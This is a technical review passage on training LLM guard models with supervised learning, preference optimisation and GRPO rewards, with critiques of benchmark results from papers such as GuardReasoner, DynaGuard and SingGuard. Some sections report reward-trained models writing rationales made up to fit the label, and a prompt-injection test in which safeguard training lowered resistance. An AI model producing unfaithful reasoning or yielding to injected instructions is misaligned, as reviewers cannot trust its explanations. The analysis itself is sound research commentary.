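Groups in which every sampled answer is wrong are one reason many developers begin with supervised training. If that training raises the probability of a correct verdict from 0.01 to 0.2, the share of groups in which all eight answers are wrong falls from 92% to 17%. The problem is worse when the model must also name a category, because a blind guess among eighteen categories is right 6% of the time, and all eight guesses are wrong in 63% of groups. *GuardReasoner-Omni* follows supervised training with a reward meant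 to make the model explore more on hard samples.

The arithmetic is also why developers select "hard" examples, meaning those the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Examples it always gets wrong are harder in the ordinary sense, but the model can't learn from them through the reward.

### Preference training on hard examples

Preference training falls between imitation and training with a reward. The developer samples answers from the model and checks their verdicts, as with a reward, but then stops sampling and trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same input.

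Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, built a guard model this way. They first had GPT-4o write reasoning for 127,544 labelled examples, with the correct labels in view, and trained Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters to imitate it. They then sampled several answers to each training example and kept the examples with both correct and incorrect answers. For a correct answer *y⁺* and an incorrect one *y⁻*, the loss is

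$$-\alpha\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The sigmoid function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *p*_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. At the start both ratios are 1, so the bracket is zero. The loss falls as the correct answer gains probability relative to the incorrect one. The constant *β* controls how strongly a given gap counts. The weight *α* ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples that produced more wrong answers.

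This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training could lower the probability of both as long as the wrong one falls faster. Liu and colleagues keep the supervised loss in the objective, with a weight of 2, to limit this.

The table shows average F1 for detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard data | 74.3% | 73.6% | 78.9% |
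| Labels only, all four data sources | 74.7% | 72.7% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning traces | 81.0% | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| Plus preferences, model's own answers | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Plus preferences, answers from several models | 82.0% | 82.6% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came before the preference stage. Preference training on the model's own answers added between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Adding answers from three other models, each trained on part of the data, raised this gain to between 0.7 and 1.0 points. The preference stage also includes a supervised loss, and no control model received the same amount of further supervised training, so some of the gain may not come from the preferences.

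The larger gain over label-only training is also hard to interpret. When the eight-billion-parameter model trained on labels from all four sources instead of WildGuard alone, its F1 for detecting refusals fell from 87.7% to 56.6%. Such a large drop from adding data suggests a problem with the label-only baseline.

In *DT-Guard*, researchers at Ant Group decide how to train on each example by having the model answer it three times. If all three verdicts are right, they skip the example. If all three are wrong, they train the model on a written explanation, because there is no correct answer to prefer. If the results are mixed, they build preference pairs. Three answers give only a rough measure of difficulty. If the model gets an example right half the time, it will get all three verdicts right one time in eight and all three wrong just as often.

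The supervised repair raised average F1 across 17 tests from 86.0% to 86.4%, and preference training then raised it to 87.8%. Scores on some tests changed much more. After the repair, F1 rose by 11.6 points on Sorry-Bench, a test of unsafe requests, and fell by 6.9 points on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Training on the persistent failures seems to have mainly made the model flag more often. Preference training then restored most of the loss on XSTest while raising Sorry-Bench a little further. That combination is better evidence for preference training than the 1.4-point average gain.

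### RSafe

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, omit supervised training. They start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, list eighteen harm categories in the prompt, and tell the model to reason before answering. Training uses about 10,000 public examples, with equal numbers of safe and harmful ones from each source. For each example the model writes four answers. An answer earns part of the reward for following the format and the rest for a correct verdict. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

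The table compares F1 for the starting model with the RSafe prompt, the trained model, and GuardReasoner's eight-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Prompt only | RSafe | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 66.8% | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 75.8% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Aegis | 81.9% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 84.0% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| BeaverTails | 71.7% | 83.2% | 87.3% |
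| XSTest responses | 37.4% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

Training with this reward raised F1 on all six tests, by about 12 points on average, or about six without XSTest. On average, RSafe scored about the same as GuardReasoner (81.8% against 82.1%), with about a thirteenth as many training examples and no reasoning from GPT-4o. But the two started from different base models and learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward made training efficient. The most useful comparison would have been with Qwen fine-tuned on the same 10,000 labels, but Zheng and colleagues did not run it. They report that a version "without reasoning" scored only slightly above the prompt-only version, but they don't define "without reasoning".

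Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on unseen categories using WildGuardTest, a dataset absent from its training. With its own eighteen categories in the prompt, RSafe had an F1 of 77.2%, the same as Llama Guard 3. It did better on adversarial prompts (66.8% against 60.9%) and worse on ordinary ones (84.5% against 87.2%). When they replaced RSafe's categories with WildGuardTest's, its overall F1 rose to 82.3%.

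They take this as generalisation to new categories, but the categories are not very new. Two of their worked examples involve private information about individuals and false or misleading information, which they describe as missing from RSafe's training list, although that list includes "Privacy & PII" and "Misinformation & Manipulation". They also did not test the untrained Qwen model with the new list, so it may have improved with that list even without RSafe's training.

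### GSPR

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds an initial stage of supervised training and a reward for naming the right category, both of which RSafe lacks. The training data combine 19 category lists, which contain 167 categories in total. Each prompt includes a sample of categories from one list. As with category deletion in Augmented Policy Training, the correct category always stays in the sample, so changing the list never turns a violation into a safe item. For the choice between safe and unsafe, this is close to training under a fixed policy.

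For the supervised start, Gemini 2.5 Flash explained 1,383 examples after seeing their labels. The reward for an answer is then

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times(\alpha_1R_{\text{safety}}+\alpha_2R_{\text{category}}),\qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2=1$$

The safety and category terms are each 1 or 0. The format term is 0 if the answer breaks the format, mixes languages or repeats itself too much, and 0.5 if it has none of these faults but is much longer than its reasoning section.

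Li and colleagues trained several versions on two base models. The table gives accuracy on the safe-or-unsafe verdict, then on the category, averaged over four tests from the training sources and four with unseen category lists.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B, familiar | Qwen2.5-7B, unseen | Qwen3-8B, familiar | Qwen3-8B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.3% / 42.0% | 86.9% / 54.5% | 83.9% / 72.1% | 92.7% / 76.5% |
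| Supervised start only | 81.9% / 68.4% | 90.2% / 72.6% | 82.7% / 69.8% | 92.2% / 75.2% |
| Safety reward, no supervised start | 85.5% / 67.3% | 92.8% / 74.1% | 84.4% / 66.0% | 93.0% / 72.2% |
| Both rewards, no supervised start | 82.3% / 54.1% | 91.0% / 56.1% | 84.1% / 74.0% | 92.1% / 77.9% |
| Both rewards, supervised start | 85.7% / 78.3% | 92.8% / 79.7% | 86.4% / 77.9% | 93.1% / 79.9% |

On Qwen3-8B, the supervised start alone made the model slightly worse, but the reward stage worked better after it than without it. This fits the argument that imitation prepares the model to produce answers that earn different rewards. Without the supervised start, Qwen2.5-7B had lower category accuracy when trained with the category reward added (54.1%) than with the safety reward alone (67.3%). This may be partly because the model rarely named the right category, so few groups had mixed results, but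 the two versions also used different format rewards.

The benefit on unseen lists depends heavily on the base model. Qwen2.5-7B gained six points on verdicts and 25 on categories, while Qwen3-8B gained only 0.4 and 3.4 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, more than half of each gain was already present after the initial supervised training on 1,383 examples.

Comparing the full method with the supervised-only version is unfair because the reward stage used a much larger training set. Li and colleagues don't report a version with supervised training on that whole set. Like Zheng and colleagues, they show that a reward improves a guard model, but not that it improves it more than supervised training on the same labels would.

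### How much data a reward needs

Liu and colleagues at Meta make the strongest claim in favour of rewards. They tested reward training on three moderation tasks from Meta's own products, and report that training on a few hundred examples this way often matches or beats supervised training on tens of thousands. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 661 examples for the first task and 200 for the third.

A saving of this size would matter in practice. At Meta, policy writers first label a few hundred examples and then train expert reviewers for a couple of months. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several more months and costs at least ten times as much.

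Better data may explain some of the advantage. Liu and colleagues chose high-quality examples for the reward stage and sampled them in the same way as the dataset that sets their standard for correct labels. The tens of thousands of supervised examples may have had noisier labels or come from a different mix of content. Liu and colleagues don't report a supervised run on the same 661 examples, which would have settled this.

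Adding a reward after supervised training on thousands of examples raised recall by 5 to 15 points at the threshold where 90% of flagged items are violations. The gain was small after supervised training on tens of thousands of examples. Liu and colleagues think that extensive imitation ties the model to the patterns it has learned and stops it from exploring. This is consistent with how training compares rewards within a group of samples, since the rewards differ little when nearly every sample gives the same verdict.

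In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B answered each of 677 training examples six times, and its verdicts disagreed on 61 of them. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 88%, compared with 87% for the full set and 79% for the examples it always got right. This result is the basis for the paper's claim that training with a reward can be a hundred times as data-efficient as supervised training.

The result fits the theory well, but the paper has two inconsistencies. The three groups contain 61, 566 and 76 examples, which add up to 703, not 677. Liu and colleagues also say that removing the always-wrong examples consistently helped, yet doing only that lowered F1 from 87% to 86%. The approach is still promising in practice, because a developer can find disputed examples before anyone labels them and send only those to the experts.

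**Scaling.** Larger groups helped a great deal on one task and little on another:

| Answers per example | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Score on task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Larger groups of answers are more likely to contain both right and wrong verdicts. If each answer has a 0.01 probability of being correct, 92% of groups of eight are all wrong, compared with 53% of groups of 64. Task 2 was probably easy enough for small groups to contain both already, as RSafe's groups of four must often have done.

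Batch size had an even larger effect. Recall on the first task, again at 90% precision, rose from 0.18 with an effective batch of 128 to 0.81 with 1,024 and 0.85 with 2,048, then levelled off. Seeing no gain with a small batch is therefore weak evidence against a reward. The study describes these trends as smooth, sigmoid-like curves, but each curve has only four or five points, and one falls from 0.65 to 0.55 at the largest group size. The data support little more than the conclusion that increases help up to a point.

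Liu and colleagues suggest that reward training mostly makes a model choose answers it could already produce. In their results on the second task, a single answer from the supervised model was correct 72% of the time, and at least half of 32 answers were correct 77% of the time. After reward training, a single answer was correct 82% of the time. If the reward had only made the model commit to its usual verdict, accuracy should have stopped near 77%, so it must also have changed some of those verdicts.

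### What the reward fails to check

With only two possible verdicts, faulty reasoning reaches the correct one about half the time, even if it has no bearing on the case, whereas in mathematics it seldom produces the right number. Responses that are correct by chance still receive the full reward, and GRPO reinforces every sentence in them.

Liu and colleagues at Meta observed this in their models. When they applied the reward directly to the base model, it increasingly ignored instructions and drifted off topic. When they began with supervised training, the explanations stayed orderly but contained more claims that neither the content nor the policy supported. They describe these as rationales made up to fit the label. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, along with a separate hallucination detector for the factual claims.

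Zheng and colleagues print a possible example of a correct verdict that contradicts the reasoning before it. When classifying a request for Superman's home address, RSafe generates reasoning that the request involves no personal information and breaks no rule, then outputs "unsafe", which matches the label. The verdict may be a misprint, since the accompanying discussion treats the case as one that RSafe missed. If the printed verdict is accurate, this answer would have received a perfect score under the training reward.

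A format reward doesn't solve the problem. RSafe's format check passes any answer that has a reasoning section, even if the section contains no reasoning. Once all the answers in a group follow the format, they receive the same bonus, which subtracting the group's mean reward cancels out, so the format reward then only discourages lapses in format.

A reward for correct verdicts does not depend on how much the model writes, so its explanations can grow or shrink during training. At Meta, they shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became empty phrases followed by a verdict. The rate of factual errors also fell, but only because the model made fewer statements.

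GSPR's answers shrank even more. On Qwen2.5-7B, they went from 291 words after the supervised start to 34 after the reward stage, while verdict accuracy rose from 81.9% to 85.7%. Li and colleagues present this as a cost saving. Short reasoning takes little compute and is evidently enough for many verdicts, but a 34-word answer is too short to take a reviewer through each category, as the supervised examples had taught the model to do.

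On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the version trained with only the safety reward gave answers that averaged 1,374 words, and 32% of them mixed English and Chinese. Adding the category reward and the stricter format reward lowered these figures to 172 words and 16%. Adding the supervised start as well lowered them to 78 words and 0.04%.

Meta's team added a reward for answers of a suitable length and another for good reasoning. The reasoning reward scored the explanation against a checklist, using either a language model or human annotations, with questions such as whether the explanation correctly compared two profile images. On the first task, F1 for Qwen3-8B was 49% with rewards for accuracy and format, 49% with the length reward added, and 61% with the checklist as well. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figures were 47%, 54% and 60%. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, but both models improved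 by about the same amount overall. However, a language model has to assess every sampled answer, which limits group size. The guard model may also learn to write whatever scores well with that judge.

Neither objective distinguishes a wrong label from a hard example. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.01, next-token training pushes the model towards it with a strength of 0.99, while GRPO with groups of eight pushes with an average strength of 0.026. Rewards therefore protect against wrong labels when the model is confident and right, but much less when it is undecided, which is also when annotators are most likely to disagree. In the rare group where one of the eight answers matches the wrong label, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65.

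Many labels may be wrong. In GuardReasoner's evaluation, Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel items on which the model disagreed with the benchmark. The corrections raised the model's average F1 on harmful prompts from 81.1% to 89.9%. This increase overstates the labelling problem, because the annotators saw the model's explanations and reviewed only its apparent errors. Llama Guard 3 gained less than one point from the same corrections. Still, a pipeline that collects every persistent failure for extra supervised training will collect mislabelled examples along with hard ones. *DT-Guard* reduces this risk by comparing the original labels with another model's and sending consistent disagreements to experts.

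These rewards don't require the model to read the policy. Li and colleagues retrained RSafe on GSPR's data with its usual fixed list of categories, then trained a second model the same way but with varied lists. On unseen lists, the varied-list model's verdicts were about 1.2 points more accurate with both base models. The gap was far larger for naming categories. With Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed-list model named them correctly 25% of the time and the varied-list model 74%.

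RSafe's prompt has no instruction to name a category, which accounts for some of that gap. But the untrained model named the right category 54% of the time, so the model lost more than half of this ability during reward training under a fixed list. Supervised training under the fixed Aegis policy similarly harmed the models in the Augmented Policy Training experiments.

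## Rewarding correct verdicts when the policy is supplied at run time

Developers of guard models for run-time policies often combine the approaches described so far by training on examples in which the policy changes, then rewarding the model for correct verdicts on such examples. Changing the policy encourages the model to use the policy text, but the effect of the reward is less clear. It may teach the model to apply rules it was not trained on, or only make verdicts more accurate on policies like those in the training data.

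*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) argues that supervised training can damage a model's existing knowledge and ability to generalise, because the model imitates text it would not have written itself. A reward should do less damage because it works on the model's own answers. Training with rewards has also made models better at following instructions, which is largely what applying a new policy involves. The argument is plausible, but where developers also report a supervised version, supervised training produced most of the improvement. The reward usually changed average scores by less than four points, and sometimes lowered them.

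### How a reward encourages use of the policy

The chef's knife is safe under "No blades, except kitchen tools" and violating under "No blades". A model that ignores the policy answers "safe" with the same probability *q* both times, so its expected reward for the pair is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1, whatever *q* is. Next-token training would at least push *q* towards 0.5, but the reward leaves the model as confident as it was.

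To earn more, the model has to treat the two prompts differently. Let the score of "safe" minus the score of "violating" be *b* + *d* under the policy with the exemption and *b* − *d* under the other, so that *d* measures how much the verdict depends on the policy. For a model that starts at *d* = 0, the two objectives push *d* upwards with these strengths:

$$\text{next-token: }\;(1-q)+q=1\qquad\qquad\text{reward: }\;2q(1-q)$$

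| Probability of "safe" under both policies | Push from next-token training | Push from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 |

With groups of eight answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises the reward's effect to about 0.93, 0.42 and 0.05. Labelled pairs still teach a model to use the policy much faster than a reward does when the model already strongly favours one verdict on a listing. GRPO also never compares the two policies directly, because every answer in a group responds to the same policy and item.

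This calculation covers only one-token verdicts. If a model writes a reasoning trace, some of its sampled answers may mention the exemption and reach a different verdict, which gives the reward something to reinforce. Even so, supervised training would probably teach the model most of how its verdict should depend on the policy, and the reward would help mainly in cases where the model's verdict varies between samples.

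### Changing the data or the objective

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) come closest to showing which matters more, the policies in the training data or the way the model learns from them. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand these to 5,000, and combined and paraphrased the rules into 40,000 policies. Typical rules are "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion". They then used language models to write conversations between customers and a company's chatbot in which the chatbot follows or breaks the rules.

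GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because language models judge single rules more reliably. The guard model has the harder task of deciding whether the chatbot broke any rule in the whole policy. Annotators checked 743 of the more difficult training examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels. The 543 test examples use rules separate from those in the training set, and people wrote a description of each scenario.

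Hoover and colleagues first gave the DynaGuard models supervised training on 80,000 examples, half from DynaBench and half from four safety datasets. A third of the examples had a reasoning trace before the label. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on 11,000 examples. They define the reward as a score for the trace and label together, but do not say how they calculated it.

They also trained several versions of Qwen3-4B on 40,000 supervised examples each. The table gives F1.

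| Training | Data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Labels only | DynaBench | 53.2% | 75.9% |
| Labels and traces, then GRPO | DynaBench | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | Safety datasets | 79.6% | 33.3% |

On custom policies, training with both the traces and the reward did no better than training on labels alone. Keeping the reward but replacing DynaBench's training data with ordinary safety data lowered the score by 42 points. Nearly all of the improvement on DynaBench therefore came from training on varied rules.

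The WildGuard results are more favourable to the full method. DynaBench's training data contain no standard harm categories, so WildGuard is the unfamiliar test for models trained only on DynaBench. Adding traces and GRPO raised their WildGuard score by 14.8 points. This is the largest gain in these experiments that might come from a reward, but it might equally come from the traces, since Hoover and colleagues report no version with traces and without GRPO.

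Another of their observations suggests that the reward adapts a model to its training policies. When they continued GRPO beyond 11,000 examples, performance kept improving on the DynaBench part of their validation data but fell on the safety part. They limited training to 11,000 examples.

Once trained, DynaGuard-8B did only slightly better when it wrote out its reasoning. Its F1 on DynaBench was 73.1% with reasoning and 72.5% without, and its average on six safety tests was 81.1% with reasoning and 79.6% without. GuardReasoner-8B, which learned to reason about a fixed set of harms, did much worse on DynaBench when it reasoned first, scoring 22.0% compared with 51.1% when it answered directly. This is probably because it went back to the harms it had learned when it reasoned.

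DynaGuard-8B still has trouble with complicated rules. It was wrong on 60.7% of the test cases involving rules with several clauses and 53.4% of those that require counting, both worse than random guessing. The 543 cases cover 16 types of difficulty, so some of these groups must be small. But the result is consistent with the rule-removal probe, in which the model changed its verdict only 36% of the time.

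The training data may explain this. A language model wrote each conversation to keep or break the rules of a particular policy, and Hoover and colleagues do not describe reusing a conversation under a policy that reverses the verdict. A model trained on such data could learn to recognise conversations in which a chatbot does something wrong, without checking closely which rule it broke.

### Partial credit for the right rules

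A reward based only on the "safe" or "violating" verdict gives full reward to a model that flags a violating item for the wrong reason. *AdaGuard* (Feng et al.) rewards the model for identifying the exact set of rules an item breaks.

Feng and colleagues' dataset, AdaptiveSafety, has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, mostly records of AI agents using tools, with between one and 100 rules per policy. Some examples keep the record but change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy, while others keep the policy but change what the agent did. The researchers started from Alibaba's fixed-policy Qwen3Guard models and used supervised training to teach them to write an analysis followed by the identifiers of the broken rules. They then applied SafePO, their variant of GRPO.

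SafePO's reward depends on two measures of overlap between the predicted and correct rules. *F*_set is the F1 between the two sets. *F*_seq is a similar score that counts only the rules that appear in the right order.

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the list is exactly right}\\ 0.8+0.15\,F_{\text{seq}} & \text{if the rules are right but the order is wrong}\\ -0.5+F_{\text{set}}+0.25\,F_{\text{seq}} & \text{for any other valid answer}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer breaks the format}\end{cases}$$

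A small penalty for long answers, at most 0.05, applies to valid answers that are not exactly right. Suppose an agent's record breaks rules R2, R5 and R9 of a policy with twenty rules. Ignoring the length penalty, the rewards are:

| Answer | *F*_set | *F*_seq | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2, R5, R9 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| R5, R2, R9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| R2, R5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| R2, R7 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
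| All twenty rules | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.17 |
| R7 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| No rule broken | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

An answer that flags the record but names only a wrong rule does as badly as one that misses the violation altogether.

Partial credit also helps with groups in which no answer is completely right. Suppose four sampled answers (SafePO samples eight) are "R2, R5", "R2, R7", "R7" and "no rule broken". A reward for exact matches would give all four the same score, so the model would learn nothing. SafePO would give them rewards of 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, which produce advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. However, the update makes "R2, R5" more likely even though it misses a violation.

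SafePO also gives the verdict, including its formatting, two thirds of the total weight in the update, and the analysis one third. With 150 tokens of analysis and ten of verdict, each verdict token weighs 30 times as much as each analysis token. Weighting all tokens equally would give the verdict about 6% of the total. A second model predicts the final reward from the text so far, and SafePO uses changes in that prediction to shift weight between tokens within each part.

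The design is careful, but the results show little evidence that it helped. The table shows accuracy on the overall verdict, followed by the share of cases in which the model named exactly the right rules.

| Model and training | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, supervised | 81.7% / 66.7% | 51.0% / 43.8% |
| 0.6B, plus SafePO | 82.6% / 68.1% | 51.4% / 44.9% |
| 4B, supervised | 89.9% / 77.2% | 72.6% / 63.4% |
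| 4B, plus SafePO | 89.3% / 76.6% | 71.8% / 63.7% |
| 8B, supervised | 88.4% / 76.2% | 74.8% / 67.4% |
| 8B, plus SafePO | 89.5% / 77.1% | 76.8% / 70.7% |

Before training, the 4B and 8B models had an accuracy of about 59% on AdaptiveSafety. Supervised training raised it by about 30 points. SafePO then lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 0.6 points and raised the 8B model's by 1.1. SafePO's best result was on DynaBench, where the 8B model gained 3.3 points in exact matches, or 18 more cases out of 543. That gain is larger than the one on AdaptiveSafety, as one would expect if the reward taught the model to use unfamiliar policies. But the 4B model's accuracy fell slightly on both tests.

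Feng and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison. They trained and evaluated each version once, and they changed part of the evaluation code between the two stages. They did not test the partial credit or the token weights separately, so it is unknown whether either helped.

### Leaving the first verdict out of the update

*SingGuard* describes a model from Ant Group that gives its verdict twice. It first answers "safe" or "unsafe", then checks each rule in the policy, and ends with the name of the broken rule or "Safe". Operators can also use a fast mode that skips the reasoning.

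However, imitation can make the opening verdict too influential. Once the model has written "unsafe", its reasoning may just justify that verdict. An ordinary reward update could worsen this. Suppose the model opens with "unsafe" for the chef's knife, finds the kitchen-tool exemption while checking the rules, and ends with "Safe". Because the final verdict is right, the update would make every token of the response more likely, including the mistaken opening. If the model instead opens with "safe" and then reasons its way to the wrong final verdict, the update would make the correct opening less likely.

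Ant Group's team therefore leaves the first token out of the update. The reward depends on the final answer and is still used to train the model on all later tokens, so the model gets credit for correcting a wrong opening verdict. Training can still change the opening verdict, because the same parameters produce every token. The team does not report a run that included the first token, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

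SingGuard's reward gives 0.8 for a correct safe-or-unsafe verdict and 0.2 for naming the correct rule. An answer that correctly flags a violation but names the wrong rule earns 0.8, whereas SafePO would give it −0.5. SingGuard's reward trains the model mainly to decide when to flag, and much less to identify the right rule.

Before the reward stage, SingGuard received supervised training on about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 that include images. Many of these examples pair the same content with edited rules and a new label. The reward stage focused on cases with changed rules.

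Accuracy under changed rules rose from 64.65% for the untrained base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to 74.15% for SingGuard with reasoning. This gain combines the effects of the data, the supervised training and the reward. The supervised version alone reached 70.90%, so supervised training accounts for about two thirds of the gain and the later stage for at most 3.25 points.

The reward may account for even less of the improvement. The 74.15% score is for answers with reasoning, and *SingGuard* does not specify whether the supervised version also used reasoning. In fast mode, the final model scored 71.95%, about one point more than the supervised version, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of 2,000 cases. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model four times the size, scored 70.85% with reasoning and no moderation training from Ant Group.

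The test has four parts of 500 cases each. The table lists the verdict under the default rules first, then the correct verdict under the rules in the prompt.

| Verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, stays unsafe | 52.4% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe, stays safe | 94.4% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe becomes safe | 73.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Safe becomes unsafe | 38.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% |

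SingGuard's gain came from better distinguishing violations from safe items, not just from flagging more. With reasoning, it flagged 66% of violations, compared with 45% for the base model, while false alarms rose only from 16% to 18%.

However, average accuracy rose less on the two parts of the test where the rules reversed the verdict (8.7 points) than on the two where the verdict stayed the same (10.3 points). When the rules no longer banned something, accuracy fell slightly, from 73.8% to 72.2%. SingGuard seems to have learned to enforce new rules but not to disregard old ones. There are no separate figures by part for the supervised version, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed to this pattern.

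### Rewarding the choice of policy

In *RePolicy*, the model has to find the applicable policy in a library before it judges an agent's behaviour. The reward has separate terms for format, retrieving the right policy and reaching the correct verdict. The training data are more than 20,000 synthetic agent records, each with its applicable policy.

Average F1 on six agent-safety benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 87.0% with supervised training and then to 88.2% with GRPO. GRPO raised scores by 1.7 to 5.3 points on five of the benchmarks but lowered the score on the sixth, OpenAgentSafety, by 9.4 points. The average gain of 1.2 points is therefore a poor guide to the change an operator would see on any one kind of task.

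The model's success rate at retrieving the right policy also rose during the reward stage, from about 94.4% to 98.5%. But the model can retrieve up to five policies, and it gets full credit if the right one is among them. The average number it retrieved rose from 1.9 to 3.2, so some of the improvement may come from retrieving more policies rather than choosing them better. The model rarely picked the synthetic decoys in the library, but the reward did not penalise it for adding real policies that did not apply.

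The verdicts also depend only weakly on the choice of policy. A version without the selection step still had an average F1 of 85.8%. When the library grew from 10 to 50 policies, the model found the right policy less often (97.1%, down from 99.4%), yet its F1 rose from 86.1% to 87.9%. The six benchmarks' own labels do not change with the policy, so a model can score well on them by having learned in general what agents should not do.

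### Rewarding agreement with experts

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the best-known model in this group, but its training is the least publicly documented. OpenAI began training the model's internal predecessor, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding agreement with human experts. The company has not published the number of examples or policies, or said whether the open models had the same reward.

The main results are in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the multi-policy test, the prompt contains several policies, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference labels for all of them. The other two columns give F1 on public datasets.

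| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Training added 11.5 to 13.8 points on the multi-policy test and only 2.5 to 4.2 on the public datasets. The difference could mean that training mostly improved the use of written policies, but the strict scoring also magnifies small differences. If each prompt had five policies and errors were independent, raising accuracy on each policy from 80% to 86% would be enough to raise the score from 32.5% to 46.3%. OpenAI does not report the number of policies per prompt.

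The smaller model leads GPT-5 by only 0.4 points and the larger one by 3.1. OpenAI calls it surprising that such small models beat GPT-5, but it does not report the size of the test set, so even the larger lead may not be reliable. OpenAI also does not say whether it trained the models on the policies in the test. If it did, they may have learned how OpenAI's experts apply those particular policies, which would be of little use to a marketplace with its own rules.

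These figures cannot show what the reward contributed, because there is no supervised version to compare with. The closest comparison is OpenAI's acknowledgement that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. Thousands of labels show how experts settle difficult cases, many of which a written policy may leave open.

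OpenAI did not train the reasoning traces directly, and warns that they can contain invented content, including statements that do not reflect the policy in the prompt.

The training may also have made the models easier to manipulate. In one test, a user tries to get the model to write "access granted" against the instructions in its system message. The 20-billion-parameter model resisted 64% of the time before the safeguard training and 51% afterwards. The larger model's rate fell from 78% to 73%. A guard model can face a similar problem when the content it is judging contains instructions. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, which it does not recommend for these models, so the rates may differ in moderation.

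### Performance on another developer's benchmark

If training on changing policies taught a general ability to apply rules, a model should do about as well on another developer's policies as on its own developer's. Feng and colleagues tested their models and the DynaGuard models on AdaptiveSafety and DynaBench, and the table gives the accuracy of each. About half the cases in each test are violations, so a model that always gives the same verdict would score about 50%.

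| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 67.3% | 74.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard-4B was 17.5 points less accurate on DynaBench than on AdaptiveSafety, its own developers' test, and DynaGuard-8B was 16 points less accurate on AdaptiveSafety than on DynaBench, its own developers' test. A difference in difficulty between the two tests can't explain both drops. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, was 12 points more accurate than DynaGuard-8B on AdaptiveSafety and six points more accurate than AdaGuard-8B on DynaBench.

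The gap between benchmarks is clearest for the smallest AdaGuard model. It scored 82.6% on AdaptiveSafety, which tests new policies and many deliberate rule changes, but barely beat chance on DynaBench. A high score on held-out policies from the same source as the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model can apply policies in general.

The policies account for only part of the gap. DynaBench consists of customer-service conversations, and Zhang and colleagues point out in *SafePyramid* that many of its rules are closer to general instructions for a chatbot. AdaptiveSafety consists mostly of agent records, which normally count as safe if the agent refuses a malicious request. DynaGuard-8B wrongly flagged about 45% of the compliant cases in AdaptiveSafety, compared with 9% in DynaBench. It may have treated a malicious request as a violation even when the agent did nothing wrong.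 The model could make that mistake about whose behaviour to judge even if it understood the rules.

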